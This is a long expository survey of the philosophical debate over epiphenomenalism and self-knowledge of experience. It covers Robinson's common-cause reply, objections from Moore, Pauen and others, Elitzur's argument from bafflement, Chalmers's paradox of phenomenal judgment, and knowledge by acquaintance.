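In one of his comparisons, a red brick breaks a window because it is heavy and hard, and its colour is irrelevant. An experience of pain might likewise cause a person to run cold water over a burn, although its painfulness plays no part. The person could then know about the experience in the ordinary causal way. But we could not learn from the broken glass that the brick was red. Similarly, the person can know that they have an experience of some kind, but the fact that it *hurts* plays no part in their knowing it. Baysan answers that when we have an experience, we may not be aware of the properties that make it conscious. This is consistent, but it gives up the claim that the person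 knows the experience hurts, which is what they seemed to know best.

He says that anyone who insists we *are* directly aware of these properties should not also hold that such awareness needs a cause. Nagasawa and Chalmers have both proposed that knowledge of an experience partly consists of the experience itself. Philosophers have debated that proposal as a theory of acquaintance.

An epiphenomenalist may also gain little by holding that experiences cause beliefs but nothing physical. Even if someone knew in this way that epiphenomenalism is true, their knowledge could not influence anything they published in its defence. Robinson makes the stronger claim that the spoken report itself can express knowledge, and to defend it he has to attack the first premise.

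### Robinson's common-cause reply

Nagasawa uses another of Goldman's examples to show that the first premise is too strong as it stands. Tom intends to go downtown on Monday, and on Sunday he tells Sally. If all goes normally, Sally knows on Sunday that he will go. But his trip has not happened yet, so it cannot have caused her belief. Tom's intention connects the two, because it leads to both the conversation on Sunday and the trip on Monday.

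Robinson (2003) holds in *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally* that the report and the experience have the same sort of connection. He explains this most fully with two diagrams, in which M is again the ache, P1 is the brain event that causes it, and P3 is a later brain event that leads to the words "my tooth hurts".

```
Interactionism               Epiphenomenalism

M                            M
↑  ↘                         ↑
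P1    P2  →  P3  →  ...      P1  →  P2  →  P3  →  ...
```

Interactionism is the dualist view that experiences cause physical events. In the diagram on the left, the ache causes P2, and P2 causes P3. An interactionist will say that P3 leads to a report that expresses knowledge of the ache. But the ache affects P3 only through P2, an ordinary brain event, and in reality a long series of such events would come between them.

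Robinson asks what feature of P3 makes the resulting report knowledge. A scientist who examined only P3 could not tell whether the ache caused it or the ache's own cause did. But P3 would not be occurring unless the ache had recently occurred. Robinson thinks this is what matters for knowledge, and that causation by the ache matters only because it is one way to ensure it. Epiphenomenalists have another way, because if only P1 normally leads to P3, and P1 always produces the ache, then P3 does not normally occur without the ache.

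The word "normally" allows for mistakes. A stray event later in the chain could produce P3 without P1, and the patient would then report a pain they did not have. The same could happen if interactionism were true, or if the pain were itself a brain event, since on every view several steps separate an experience from the report of it.

Robinson's example of the barometer and the storm also supports his claim about knowledge. A sailor who sees the barometer fall can know that a storm is coming, although neither causes the other. The sailor doesn't need to know about the air pressure that connects them.

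The two diagrams differ, in a way that bears on the argument, over what would have happened if P1 had occurred exactly as it did but without the ache. On the interactionist view the patient would have made no report, because P2 needed the ache. On the epiphenomenalist view the patient would still have said "my tooth hurts." If P1 had not happened either, there would have been no report on either view. Robinson can answer that P1 without the ache breaks the psychophysical laws, and that we do not usually ask whether someone would still be right if the laws of nature were different. That is a fair answer as long as we have reason to rely on the laws.

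He also thinks the first premise seems so obvious because we model all knowledge on perception. Perception requires a causal link because the thing perceived and our idea of it are different. A noise is a wave in the air, and the brain represents it by something that is not a wave. But Robinson observes that while a trumpet can sound one way or another, there is no further way that the *sound* sounds. If we perceived our experiences as we perceive trumpets, the brain would need one state to represent the trumpet and another to represent the experience of the trumpet. He thinks a single brain event represents the trumpet, causes the experience, and enables the listener to report on either one, depending on the situation.

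In *Knowing epiphenomena* (2006), Robinson went further and argued that the perceptual model undermines itself. If knowing one mental event required it to cause a second, knowing the second would require a third, and so on forever. Strøm-Hansen, who generally defends Robinson, rejects this argument. A pain might cause a belief that one is in pain, and the belief might cause a report. The person can then know about the pain without knowing about the belief, so no regress begins and the model remains a possible account of self-knowledge. Robinson doesn't need to refute the model, only to show that a report can express knowledge without it.

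### Learning the word "red"

A brain event can reliably accompany an experience without producing a report that describes it correctly, so Robinson adds an account of how people learn words for sensations. A child looks at tomatoes and fire engines while adults say "red". The tomatoes cause certain events in the child's brain, the spoken words cause others, and the child's brain comes to associate the two. Later, brain events like those the tomatoes caused lead the child to say "red". According to epiphenomenalism, those same events also cause the child's sensation. So when the child grows up and reports a red sensation, the word refers to the kind of sensation that red things normally give that person.

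Robinson's account changes the verdict on an earlier example used against epiphenomenalism, in which the psychophysical laws had always paired the brain events of toothache with a tickle. It seemed that the patient would say "my tooth hurts" and be wrong. But if Robinson is right, the patient would have learned "hurts" as a word for that tickle, so the statement would be true. The account also gives the word something to refer to, which helps with Shoemaker's worry that nobody could name a feature that has no effects.

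The account of word learning works less well for what people say further about their sensations. The patient may add that the pain is horrible, or that it is more like last year's earache than an itch. Brain events produce these remarks too, and the remarks could all be false if different laws paired those events with mild or unrelated feelings. If the laws attached no experience to the events, even the simplest report would be false, because there would be no sensation for "red" or "hurts" to pick out. The account therefore assumes that laws attach experiences to brain events, and that they do so in a regular way.

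### Moore's grains of sand and stopped clock

Dwayne Moore attacked Robinson's reply in 2012 with three objections. Robinson published an answer in 2013, and Strøm-Hansen answers each objection in turn.

Moore's objection about irrelevance is that a common cause is too weak a link for knowledge. In Moore's example, a twig floating down a stream knocks two grains of sand off a rock where the stream forks. One grain drifts left and stops at the bank, while the other drifts right and travels a kilometre before a log stops it. The movements of the two grains have a common cause, but what happens to one grain is irrelevant to what happens to the other.

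Strøm-Hansen replies that the fates of the grains are an accident, whereas epiphenomenalists hold that P1 produces the ache by law. Moore anticipated this objection and altered the story so that the first grain reaches the bank only if the second reaches the log. He said the grains would still be irrelevant to each other, because each depends only on events in its own branch of the stream. Strøm-Hansen thinks this assumes the point in dispute, that relevance requires a causal link. He also thinks the altered story loses its force, because if the two grains were bound together by law, a person who saw one stop at the log could safely conclude that the other was at the bank.

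Strøm-Hansen seems right about this, and the altered story even supports Robinson, as long as the person knows about the law. Someone who didn't know about it could watch the log without learning anything about the bank.

Moore's second objection is that we do not know about the law. Epiphenomenalists accept that P1 could have caused some other experience, or none, and Moore asks how anyone can tell that this is not the case in our world. Introspection does not reveal neurons, so it cannot show which brain events go with which experiences. A person who watched a live scan of their own brain while attending to their experiences would find only particular cases of a brain event and an experience occurring together, and Moore thinks that this would fall short of a law.

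Strøm-Hansen agrees that we cannot be certain the law holds. But we also cannot rule out that a demon is deceiving us about the physical world, and we still say that people know where their shoes are. If the link between P1 and the ache is in fact reliable, reports of aches express knowledge, even though they might have been wrong.

Moore's point about particular cases should not trouble an epiphenomenalist much, since scientists establish every law from particular cases. The scanner case is more awkward, because when the person in the scanner says "pain now", P1 or something like it causes the words. The words would match the scan just as well if P1 produced an itch or no experience at all. Anyone else reading the results has only the words and the scan, so no laboratory record of this kind could count against the law. Only the person in the scanner seems able to test it, by privately comparing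 what they feel with what they see on the screen.

The last objection concerns luck. Moore borrows an example from Bertrand Russell in which someone reads 5:40 from a usually reliable clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. The belief is true by luck, so it is not knowledge. Moore says the brain event behind reports of pain is like the stopped clock. In one possible world it causes pain, but in many others it causes itchiness or jealousy, and the reports are false there.

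The comparison fails for the reason Strøm-Hansen gives. The stopped clock is unreliable in our own world, where it is wrong nearly all day. Any working clock is broken in some possible world, and gravity is different in others, but these possibilities do not prevent us from knowing the time or the paths of the planets. If they did, interactionists would have the same problem, since the law by which pain leads people to say "pain" could have linked that word to itches. Whether it is a remarkable coincidence that we live under laws that make our reports true is a separate question, which arises even if we know the reports are true.

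### Can there be evidence for the laws?

Michael Pauen sharpened the worry about psychophysical laws in 2006. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was willing to grant that we know at each moment what we are experiencing. That should let the person in the scanner notice that P1 is occurring with pain *now*. To have evidence of a law, they must also know that P1 occurred with pain before, which means relying on memory.

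But memory depends on traces in the brain, and on the epiphenomenalist view, only the brain events that accompany experiences leave traces. Suppose that until this morning P1 produced itches, or produced nothing. The traces would be the same, and the person would still seem to remember a long series of pains. Pauen concludes that epiphenomenalists cannot have any evidence that our world has psychophysical laws. Jackson's remark about false memory traces is closely related, since he too saw that a trace could be the same whatever the person had felt.

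Alexander Staudacher replied in the same year that Pauen asks too much. Nobody can prove that they are not a brain in a vat receiving the same signals a normal brain gets from its body, but we still know about tables and chairs, and physicists can do their work without settling the question. To know something, we only have to rule out the relevant alternatives, and a world without psychophysical laws may not be one of them. Staudacher adds that one could construct equally unanswerable challenges for interactionists.

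Robinson suggests that physicalists also face a skeptical problem about past experience. Suppose that pain is identical with a neural property combined with a phase of the Moon, while memory traces depend on the neural property alone. People would then be mistaken about many of their past pains and could never find out. Physicalists do not feel obliged to give evidence against this possibility before asserting their view, and epiphenomenalists can ask to be held to the same standard.

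The parallels help epiphenomenalists, though they are not perfect. Someone who believes in tables can say that tables are part of the best explanation of why people seem to remember them. Epiphenomenalists cannot say this about past pains, because on their view the brain fully explains the memory. They can appeal to simplicity instead. If P1 produces pain now, it is simpler to suppose that it always has than that the laws changed this morning, just as it is simpler to leave the Moon out of the theory of pain.

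This answer depends on Pauen's initial concession that we know what we are experiencing now. Robinson's common-cause reply is meant to explain that knowledge, but it relies on the laws, since a report of pain expresses knowledge only if P1 brings pain with it. So an epiphenomenalist who uses present experience as evidence for the laws, and the laws to explain knowledge of present experience, is reasoning in a circle. One way to avoid the circle is to say, with Strøm-Hansen, that a reliable connection is enough for knowledge whether or not anyone can show that it is reliable, so that we know our experiences *if* the laws hold.

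Robinson suggests that evolution makes reports of experience generally reliable, as it does perception. Selection can have shaped the path from a damaged tooth to P1, and selection and learning together can explain why P1 leads to the word "hurts". But neither could have corrected a missing or mismatched ache, just as neither could have corrected the imaginary animals' delight at a burn. The link between P1 and the ache depends only on the psychophysical laws, which the common-cause reply assumes.

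## 1989 to 1996: Elitzur, Chalmers and the paradox of phenomenal judgment

Robinson's common-cause reply is about whether a person who says "my tooth hurts" can know that it does. Even if the reply succeeds, epiphenomenalism still implies that brain events produce the words and the ache contributes nothing. This is odd for toothache, and it seems odder when the words are about consciousness itself, as when a philosopher writes that no physical theory could explain what pain is like. In 1989 Avshalom Elitzur, a physicist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, argued that physics alone could not account for such remarks. Chalmers thought that physics could, and in 1996 he tried to work out what follows.

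### Elitzur's argument from bafflement

Elitzur's paper appeared in the Winter 1989 issue of *The Journal of Mind and Behavior* (volume 10, number 1). In the abstract, he wrote that scientifically minded theories of mind assume physics can in principle explain all behaviour, which makes consciousness "completely passive". He claimed to know of one behaviour for which this assumption fails.

Elitzur spells out the argument in a 2009 book chapter, *Consciousness Makes a Difference*. He begins with ordinary behaviour, which does not support his case. If Alice kisses Bob, most people would say that she does it because of how she feels about him, but a physicalist or an epiphenomenalist can say that signals from Bob set off processes in her brain that moved her lips. Elitzur calls the brain's processing a *percept* and the felt quality that goes with it a *quale* (plural *qualia*). The percept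 seems to be enough to produce any ordinary act. His Qualia Inaction Postulate is the assumption that this is always so, and that people would behave exactly as they do if there were no qualia.

Then Alice and Bob break up, and she begins to wonder why sadness feels like anything. Neuroscience doesn't help. She argues about the question, goes to conferences and perhaps writes a paper. According to Elitzur, she finds qualia baffling because she has them. If he is right, something nonphysical helped cause a physical event, and the postulate is false.

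Anyone who wants to keep the postulate needs another explanation, and Elitzur thinks the only candidate is that Alice has made a mistake. If she believed in the evil eye, we would attribute that to faulty reasoning, not to an evil eye. Perhaps faulty reasoning also makes her think that qualia differ from brain processes. But mistakes have causes, so Elitzur takes his opponents to predict that neuroscientists will find the fault that has misled so many otherwise intelligent people. He predicts that they won't find it. He accepts that the physicalists would win and the mind-body problem would be over if someone showed that physical laws alone oblige an intelligent system to say that it has qualia distinct from its percepts.

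Elitzur suggests a test in which a computer that can converse as well as a person is asked what red is. If it described only a wavelength and its own light sensors, he would conclude that it has no qualia. But it might add that there is something about seeing red that it cannot convey, and that it cannot be sure other people see red in the same way. Its builders would know that they had not programmed it to make such remarks, and Elitzur thinks that real qualia would then be the only explanation. The test would be worthless for a machine that had learned to talk from human writing, since it could have picked up the remarks from us. Even for other machines, the test assumes that a system without experience would not talk this way unless it had been programmed to, and Chalmers had already described how a system's design might lead it to do so without such programming.

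Elitzur accepts interactionist dualism reluctantly. He calls it the view he dislikes most, because he believes that a nonphysical influence on the brain would violate conservation of energy and momentum. Some dualists hope to avoid this problem by having the influence act through quantum randomness. Elitzur replies that the influence would have to be either random or systematic. A random influence could not make someone reach for the red rose every time, and a systematic one would bring order to a disordered process without using energy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. He may overstate the conflict with physics, since, as Papineau points out, conservation laws alone do not rule out special mental forces. Interactionist dualism does allow Elitzur to give feelings a role in evolution. A rabbit's fear might make it slightly faster, and natural selection can build on small advantages.

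In 1993 the psychologist Roger Shepard argued that no analysis of the physical processes in a brain seems able to capture the quality of an experience, yet some such analysis should be able to explain how a person came to type that very thought. He suggested that we may have to accept this.

### Judgments about a rose and judgments about seeing it

Chalmers took up the problem in the fifth chapter of *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and named it the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He first needed a word for what a person and their zombie twin have in common when both say "I am in pain". "Belief" was risky, because some philosophers think that an experience can be part of a belief about it, and a zombie could not have a belief of that kind. Chalmers chose "judgment" for what is left of a belief after one subtracts any experience that belongs to it. Roughly, a system judges that something is so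 if it tends to say yes when asked, and to act accordingly given its other beliefs and desires. *Phenomenal judgments* are the judgments connected with experience, and he sorts them into three orders:

- *First-order:* "That's red!" This goes along with an experience, but it is about the thing a person sees, such as a rose.
- *Second-order:* "I'm having a red sensation now." This is about the experience.
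- *Third-order:* "Sensations are mysterious." This is about experience in general. "Conscious experience does not exist" belongs here too.

Chalmers sees no great difficulty in judgments about the rose, and he is not much troubled that ordinary behaviour can be explained without experience. We can explain why someone reaches for a book by saying that their visual system has registered where the book is. We can explain a concert-goer's sigh at an exquisite movement by how the brain processes and responds to the sound. Chalmers finds it surprising, but not a serious problem, that this explanation does not need the beauty of the sound as the listener hears it.

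A rose helps to explain why someone says "That's red", but on Chalmers's view the red sensation does not help to explain why they say they are having one. "My tooth hurts" is also a remark about a sensation, since a patient can say it truly when the tooth is healthy. Generally, when people judge something truly and reliably, the thing they judge about is part of the explanation for their judgment. For example, astronomers judge that there are stars and planets partly because there are. We can explain some people's belief in UFOs without supposing that UFOs exist, but those people may well be wrong. Chalmers thinks that we are conscious and that we know we are.

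### The twin who writes the same book

Chalmers illustrates the difficulty with his zombie twin in the universe next door. The twin talks about consciousness all the time, writes chapter after chapter on its mysteries, and professes a special love of deep greens and purples. He also argues with zombie materialists, although materialism is true in his universe.

The twin's physical behaviour is not miraculous, so it has an explanation, which cannot include consciousness because his universe has none. The same processes go on in Chalmers's body, so whatever explains the twin's sentences also explains Chalmers's. The explanation of Chalmers's book about consciousness therefore does not depend on his being conscious. Chalmers adds that the twin reasons in the same way, pities his own zombie twin for worrying about a consciousness the zombie lacks, and remains certain that he himself is conscious.

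Chalmers uses his zombie twin to separate what we need to explain our talk about experience from what happens to accompany that talk. He found the result "at once delightful and disturbing". Elitzur found it absurd that a philosopher would write a book on the enigma of qualia and then say he would have written the same book without having any.

Elitzur asks why a being with no qualia would be baffled by them, and Chalmers begins to answer this in his chapter. He describes an artificial system that perceives its surroundings and can reflect on what it perceives. If someone asked how it knew that there was a red tricycle in front of it, it would probably reply that it just sees the tricycle, and that the tricycle just looks red. It would not reply that sensors 78 to 84 are active, because an efficiently designed system has no use for such detail about its own workings. Its engineers know that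 red puts it into one state and blue into another, but the system cannot discover this by reflecting. If it reflected long enough, it might wonder why red looks *this* way, and how electronic circuits could explain that. Chalmers concludes that claims about consciousness are not surprising, even though consciousness itself is.

A complete version of this explanation would meet Elitzur's condition for physicalism to succeed. Chalmers doesn't think meeting it would be enough, because experience would still need explaining even if we could explain what we say about it.

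Elitzur answers with what he calls the Asymmetry Proof. Chalmers can conceive of a being just like himself but without qualia, which Elitzur names Charmless. According to Chalmers, Charmless is puzzled by the gap between what it knows about its own perceptual machinery and the direct way it perceives red. Elitzur asks whether Charmless could conceive of a being just like itself but without that direct perception. He thinks it could not, because physical law guarantees that such a being would also perceive red directly. He concludes that Chalmers and Charmless are puzzled by different things, so the explanation of Charmless's puzzlement does not carry over to ours.

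Elitzur's proof fails because he wrongly assumes that Charmless could not imagine its circuits without its direct perception. Physical law guarantees that ice floats on water, but a child can still imagine ice that sinks. Charmless is puzzled because it cannot see how its perception comes from its circuits, so nothing prevents it from imagining the circuits without the perception. If it is a physical duplicate of Chalmers, it will certainly say that it can. Elitzur's original question remains unanswered, though, because Chalmers's tricycle story is a sketch. Somebody would have to fill it in before we could be confident that brains without experience would produce *all* of our talk about experience.

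### Four premises

Chalmers derives the paradox from four statements:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. The physical facts fix what we judge about consciousness.
3. The physical facts do not fix whether there is any consciousness.
4. We know that we are conscious.

Here, some facts "fix" others if there is no coherent way for the first to be the same and the others different. For example, the facts about every molecule in a lake fix whether the lake is frozen.

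If the physical facts determine our judgments and the physical world is causally closed, then there is a complete physical explanation of why we judge that we are conscious. If the physical facts do not determine whether consciousness exists, that explanation neither includes nor implies consciousness. Consciousness is then *explanatorily irrelevant* to our judgments about it. But we are supposed to know that we are conscious, and it is hard to see how a judgment can be knowledge if the fact it is about plays no part in explaining why we make it.

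The four statements are in tension, but they contradict each other only if one adds that nobody can know a fact unless it helps explain why they judge that it holds. Chalmers accepts all four and rejects the added claim, because he thinks that having an experience can itself justify the belief that one is having it. Other philosophers reject one of the four.

Interactionists, including Elitzur, deny causal closure. Physicalists like Shoemaker say that the physical facts do fix whether there is consciousness. Others think that nobody is conscious in the full sense, and so deny that anyone knows they are. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* holds that the most defensible argument for this last view restates Chalmers's paradox, and threatens our justification for beliefs about experience but not experience itself.

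One can also deny that the physical facts fix our judgments. In *Dualism all the way down*, Yetter-Chappell (2022) imagines that she and her zombie twin both scratch a mosquito bite and say "Itchiness feels like this." Their matching behavior suggests that they share a belief, formed in the same way. The twin's belief is false and unjustified, so hers would be unjustified too. Yetter-Chappell replies that they do not share a belief. She suggests that we think about itchiness by using an itch, which becomes part of the thought, much as we can think about a song whose name we have forgotten by running through the tune. The twin has no itch, so she cannot have the same thought.

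Chalmers has some sympathy with this idea and defends a version of it. But he set it aside when he posed the paradox, because the twin would still make the same sounds and press the same keys, though it may mean something else by "itchiness", or nothing at all. It is still puzzling that the feeling of an itch should be irrelevant to the noises people make when they describe one. Yetter-Chappell's proposal therefore bears on whether we know our experiences but does little to explain our reports of them.

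### Causes, explanations and the case of memory

Chalmers does not commit himself to epiphenomenalism, because he thinks philosophers understand causation too poorly to settle the question. He can imagine several ways in which experience might turn out to be a cause. Some followers of David Hume, for example, think that one kind of event causes another if events of the first kind are always followed by events of the second. On that view, pain might well cause people to say "it hurts", even if neurons alone are enough to produce the words, because the words regularly follow the pain. Chalmers rejects this view because two things can reliably go together without either causing the other, like Robinson's barometer and storm.

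Even if Hume's followers are right and pain counts as a cause, the neural explanation of the words "it hurts" is still complete, and it still does not imply that anything hurts. Explanatory irrelevance is therefore a harder charge to answer than causal irrelevance. A philosopher can sometimes answer the causal charge by adopting a different theory of causation, but the new theory adds nothing to the neural explanation.

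One might object that the charge proves too much. A physiologist could explain every movement of a person's hand without using the word "memory", and a physicist could describe the molecules in a kettle without using the word "temperature". We don't conclude from this that memory is irrelevant to behaviour, or temperature to boiling.

Chalmers answers that the physical facts already imply the facts about memory and temperature. In his comparison, someone explains a man's wish for female company by saying that he is male and unmarried. This doesn't make his being a bachelor irrelevant, because a bachelor is an unmarried man. Similarly, a description of how neurons store the effects of past events and later use them is a more detailed description of memory. We cannot coherently imagine a physical duplicate of a person, living in the same surroundings with the same past, who remembers nothing.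 But if zombies are conceivable, we can imagine a physical duplicate who feels nothing, so describing the neurons is not another way of describing feeling.

Chalmers accepts ordinary explanations that mention experience, such as that someone pulled their hand from a flame because it hurt. Hurting and pulling away are, after all, regularly connected. But he thinks this regularity depends on physical regularities, and that a more basic explanation leaves out the pain.

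### Views on which experience is a cause

Many physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They hold that pain is a brain state in the way that water is H2O, a fact that people had to discover because it does not follow from the meanings of the words. On this view pain causes reports of pain, because the brain state does. Chalmers argues that the paradox affects these physicalists almost as much as dualists. There is a physical explanation of why the zombie they conceive of says "I am in pain". The same explanation applies to us, and it does not imply that we feel anything.

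Physicalists reply that someone who explains the remark "my tooth hurts" by citing the right brain state has mentioned the ache, just as someone who says a pipe burst because the H2O in it froze has mentioned water. Chalmers rejects this because he thinks one thing explains another only if the *concepts* involved are connected. Enough chemistry would let anyone work out that H2O is the stuff in rivers and taps, but in his view no amount of neuroscience would let Mary work out what the brain state is like for the person who has it.

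Whether the paradox applies to these physicalists therefore depends on whether explanation relates the facts themselves or facts under particular descriptions. If it relates the facts themselves, they can say that experience does explain our reports, and that we just don't recognise it under its neural description. This seems reasonable, but they must still admit that a scientist could explain everything people say about pain without finding any reason to think that pain hurts.

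Chalmers makes the same point against Russellian monism, although it is the way of giving experience a causal role that attracts him most. Physics describes a particle by what it does. A particle's mass, for example, is a matter of how it responds to forces, and physics does not describe the inner nature of the thing that responds. Russellian monists propose that this inner nature is experience, or something from which experience is built. Experience would then have a causal role in every physical event. But the physical explanation of a report needs only the pattern of effects, and one can imagine the same pattern with a different inner nature. Chalmers answers that anyone who imagines this has replaced the real cause with something else. He still concedes that experience remains absent from the explanation.

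Chalmers thinks interactionists are no better off. The neuroscientist John Eccles proposed nonphysical units called psychons, which influence the brain. One could fully describe how psychons affect neurons and one another without mentioning that they feel like anything. If so, we can imagine a zombie that has psychons. Elitzur quotes Chalmers's remark that interactionism does not help, but he responds only to the zombie twin and does not address the psychons. He could say that a quale, unlike a psychon, is nothing except its felt quality, so nothing would remain without the feeling. Chalmers would then ask what the feeling adds to a list of its effects, as he also asks Russellian monists.

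### Does the zombie story assume its conclusion?

The philosopher Glenn Braddock thinks that Chalmers has assumed what he needs to prove. Braddock, in *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, borrows a distinction from Ned Block between three claims that people may have in mind when they say that pain without feeling is possible:

- My own pain could lose its feeling, and it would have the same causes and effects.
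- Some other creature could have a substitute for pain, with no feeling but with all the same causal powers.
- Some other creature could have a substitute that plays the same part in its mental life but differs in other ways, for instance in how it shows up on a brain scan.

Only the claim about my own pain implies that the feeling does nothing. Block's mousetrap example illustrates the same point as the spring-driven clock. Some traps work without a spring, but the spring still matters in those that have one.

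Braddock thinks that Chalmers's examples support only the claim that a system built from substitutes for neurons might lack experience. Chalmers asks us to imagine the people of China organised to copy the workings of a brain, or a duplicate of himself with silicon chips for neurons. Most of us can believe that such a system might feel nothing. He then asks us to replace the silicon with neurons, and says that this change could not guarantee experience. Braddock objects that we found the silicon case believable because silicon differs from neurons. Perhaps chips are so efficient that the duplicate can do without experience, whereas a creature made of neurons cannot. Once the duplicate is physically identical to Chalmers, only someone who already thinks that experience makes no difference to what neurons do can believe that it feels nothing.

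The American philosopher John Perry also objected that the zombie argument assumes epiphenomenalism. Chalmers (2004), in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, replied that its premises do not depend on epiphenomenalism, since many philosophers who reject that view accept one or another of them. Block accepts that zombies are conceivable, for example, and the interactionist Richard Swinburne accepts the step from conceivable to possible. The possibility of zombies does not imply epiphenomenalism either. An interactionist can suppose that minds fill gaps in the physical causes of our behaviour, and that in the zombies' world the same movements happen with nothing to fill the gaps. That world would contain many unexplained events, but Chalmers sees nothing impossible about them.

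This is a good defence of the zombie argument against physicalism, although *The Zombie Attack, Perry's Parry, and a Riposte* still finds some merit in Perry's charge as a way for physicalists to defend themselves. It is less complete as a reply to Braddock, because if a zombie's movements may have no explanation, we cannot infer from the zombie alone that *our* movements have an explanation that leaves out experience. Braddock is right that the thought experiment does not by itself show what experience does. But Chalmers's paradox does not depend on it for that, because causal closure is a separate premise, supported by evidence from physiology.

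Braddock could avoid the paradox by denying closure, but he does not seem to want to. He suggests that each experience is identical with some physical event, and he agrees with Chalmers that we cannot define consciousness in physical or functional terms. That puts him close to the physicalists who grant that zombies are conceivable, and he needs their answer to the charge that consciousness is explanatorily irrelevant.

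He does offer a positive case for experience as a cause. He says that in creatures like us, experience seems always to accompany information that is available for speech and reasoning. A road map is more useful than a list of directions when a road is closed, and experience is rich and detailed in the same way, so it seems well suited to guiding us. But epiphenomenalists also expect experience and available information to go together, since they think the same brain processes produce both.

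Braddock's other example comes from Daniel Dennett. Someone walks into a room, sees wallpaper covered with hundreds of pictures of Marilyn Monroe, and says "Hey, nice wallpaper." The brain might encode the scene dot by dot, or by labelling each region with a number for its colour. The person would make the remark either way, so Braddock concludes that what matters is how the wallpaper looks to them. This shows that the details of the code do not matter, but not that the experience does, because both codes carry the same information about the wallpaper, and a zombie's brain would carry it too. The remark is also mainly about the wallpaper, and Chalmers was never much worried by such remarks.

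### Lucy and Lucy1

In *Property Dualism, Epistemic Normativity and the Limits of Naturalism*, Christian Onof accepts the zombies but finds a difficulty that does not involve them. Onof compares two conscious women. Lucy has normal colour vision and is looking at a red rose. Her twin Lucy1 lives in a possible world that is physically identical to ours, but where all visual experience is black and white until a certain moment, when it becomes like ours. Lucy1 is looking at the same kind of rose at that moment, and her experience of it turns red. When asked whether anything changed, Lucy says no, and so does Lucy1, because she has the same brain.

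Onof argues that a dualist like Chalmers cannot give a satisfactory account of Lucy1. If she notices the change, she sincerely denies something she believes at that moment. If she cannot notice it, then people cannot always notice what their experience is like, contrary to what Chalmers says. Chalmers can tell himself apart from his zombie twin by pointing out that he has experiences and the twin has none, but Lucy cannot tell herself apart from Lucy1 this way, because both have experiences. She also cannot tell from anything she says or remembers that her own colours did not appear a moment ago.

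Chalmers could answer, as Staudacher answered Pauen, that the possibility of being a brain in a vat is no easier to rule out. Onof thinks the cases differ because what other people say and do corroborates our beliefs about tables, which leaves little room for a rival hypothesis. If experience has no effect on behaviour, it could vary wildly without leaving any evidence to check. Pauen's doubts about remembered pains arise for the same reason. Onof thinks Lucy can be sure only of what she is experiencing at this instant, at most, and that this is not enough for a theory that starts from the certainty of being conscious.

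## 1996 to 2022: Knowledge of experience by acquaintance

Chalmers keeps all four premises of his paradox, so he has to explain how people can know they are conscious when consciousness does not help to explain why they judge that they are. In *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment*, the chapter of *The Conscious Mind* that sets out the problem, he uses his zombie twin to put the case against himself:

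1. Chalmers and his twin both judge that they are conscious.
2. The same kind of brain process produces both judgments.
3. The twin's judgment is false, and nothing justifies it.
4. If the same kind of process produces two judgments, they are equally justified.
5. So nothing justifies Chalmers's judgment either.

Chalmers rejects the fourth step. He thinks a belief about one's own experience is justified by something other than the process that produced it, and he argues for this by showing what is wrong with an easier answer.

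### Why a reliable process is not enough

On a reliabilist theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if the process that produces it usually produces true beliefs, as looking at a chair does and hallucinating one does not. The theory seems well suited to Chalmers's difficulty. People in our world who judge that they are having an experience are nearly always right, while people in the twin's world are always wrong, so the same brain process would be reliable here and unreliable there. Robinson's common-cause reply relies on a similar idea.

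Chalmers thinks a reliable link is not enough. If only such a link supports a belief, the believer cannot rule out that the link is missing. We accept this for chairs, because we can know in the everyday sense that there is a chair in the room without being certain of it. But Chalmers holds that we *are* certain that we are conscious. He notes that in the sceptical stories philosophers tell, the brain in a vat always has the same experiences as the person whose life it imitates. They don't ask you to worry that you might now be experiencing flashing yellow and green lights and a deafening noise, because you can tell that you are not. Chalmers also rejects causal theories of this knowledge, because any causal link might have been absent.

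An opponent can deny that we are certain that we are conscious. Chalmers answers that if our evidence left it open that we are zombies, we ought to conclude that we are zombies, because that would be a much simpler view of the world. This argument has some force for an epiphenomenalist, because if experiences explain nothing that people say or do, we have little reason to believe in them without more direct evidence.

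### The experience as evidence

Chalmers himself answers that the experience justifies the belief. A person who believes they are having a bright red experience has the red experience as evidence. If a dull green one replaced it, they would lose that evidence, even if they went on making the same judgment. He calls this relation between people and their experiences *acquaintance*, a term that Bertrand Russell and others had used before him. It involves no causal chain, because anyone who has an experience is already acquainted with it.

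Acquaintance with an experience gives a person evidence about it, but is not itself knowledge. People never form beliefs about many of their experiences, such as the pressure of a shoe they have worn all day. A distracted person can also misuse the evidence and believe something false about their experience.

Chalmers can now say that he differs from his twin in having evidence for his judgments, though the same process produces the twin's judgments too. One objection is that he would have made the same judgments even without the experience. He answers that this does not take away the evidence he has. A mother might be so loyal that she would believe in her son's innocence whatever happened, but a film showing him in another city on the day of the crime would still give her excellent evidence that he is innocent.

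Chalmers again answers "So what?" to the objection that his zombie twin would claim to have the same evidence. In his view, the twin's claim shows that other people cannot tell which of the two they are dealing with, but not that Chalmers himself cannot tell. Another objection is that if a belief is in the brain, whatever justifies it must be there too. Chalmers replies that the question is whether *he* is justified, not whether his brain is, and that if dualism is true, there is more to him than his brain.

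Not all epiphenomenalists think they need acquaintance as an extra relation. Robinson, in *Dispensing with experiential acquaintance*, concludes that we do not need it to explain how beliefs about experience are justified. Chalmers would probably say that the justification that remains without acquaintance is too weak to make us certain.

### Remembering and naming experiences

The same chapter discusses two other things that seem to require experiences to have effects. One is memory. An adult may remember the tangy smell of mothballs in a childhood closet, and we ordinarily think a person remembers something only if it helped cause the memory. If experiences cause nothing, the experience of that smell did not help cause the adult's memory of it.

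Chalmers answers that there is a causal chain, but that the experience of the smell is not part of it. When the child opened the closet, a brain state accompanied the experience, and the child may have formed a belief about the smell that acquaintance justified. That brain state led to others, and eventually to the adult's belief about what the closet smelled like. He thinks this is enough for memory. If someone insists on a stricter use of "remember", he is willing to say that we "pseudo-remember" our experiences.

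Yetter-Chappell adds that, in the adult's mind, the stored trace produces a new experience that resembles the old one and becomes part of the adult's remembering. A person who seems to remember being Napoleon has such an experience but not the trace. Anthony Rudd complained that on such accounts "the reality of memory has been lost", leaving only its appearance. Yetter-Chappell replies that opponents of epiphenomenalism may well dislike its account of memory, but that a paradox would have to show that the view fails by its own standards.

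That seems a fair reply to Rudd, but it does not remove Pauen's doubt about whether we can trust such memories.

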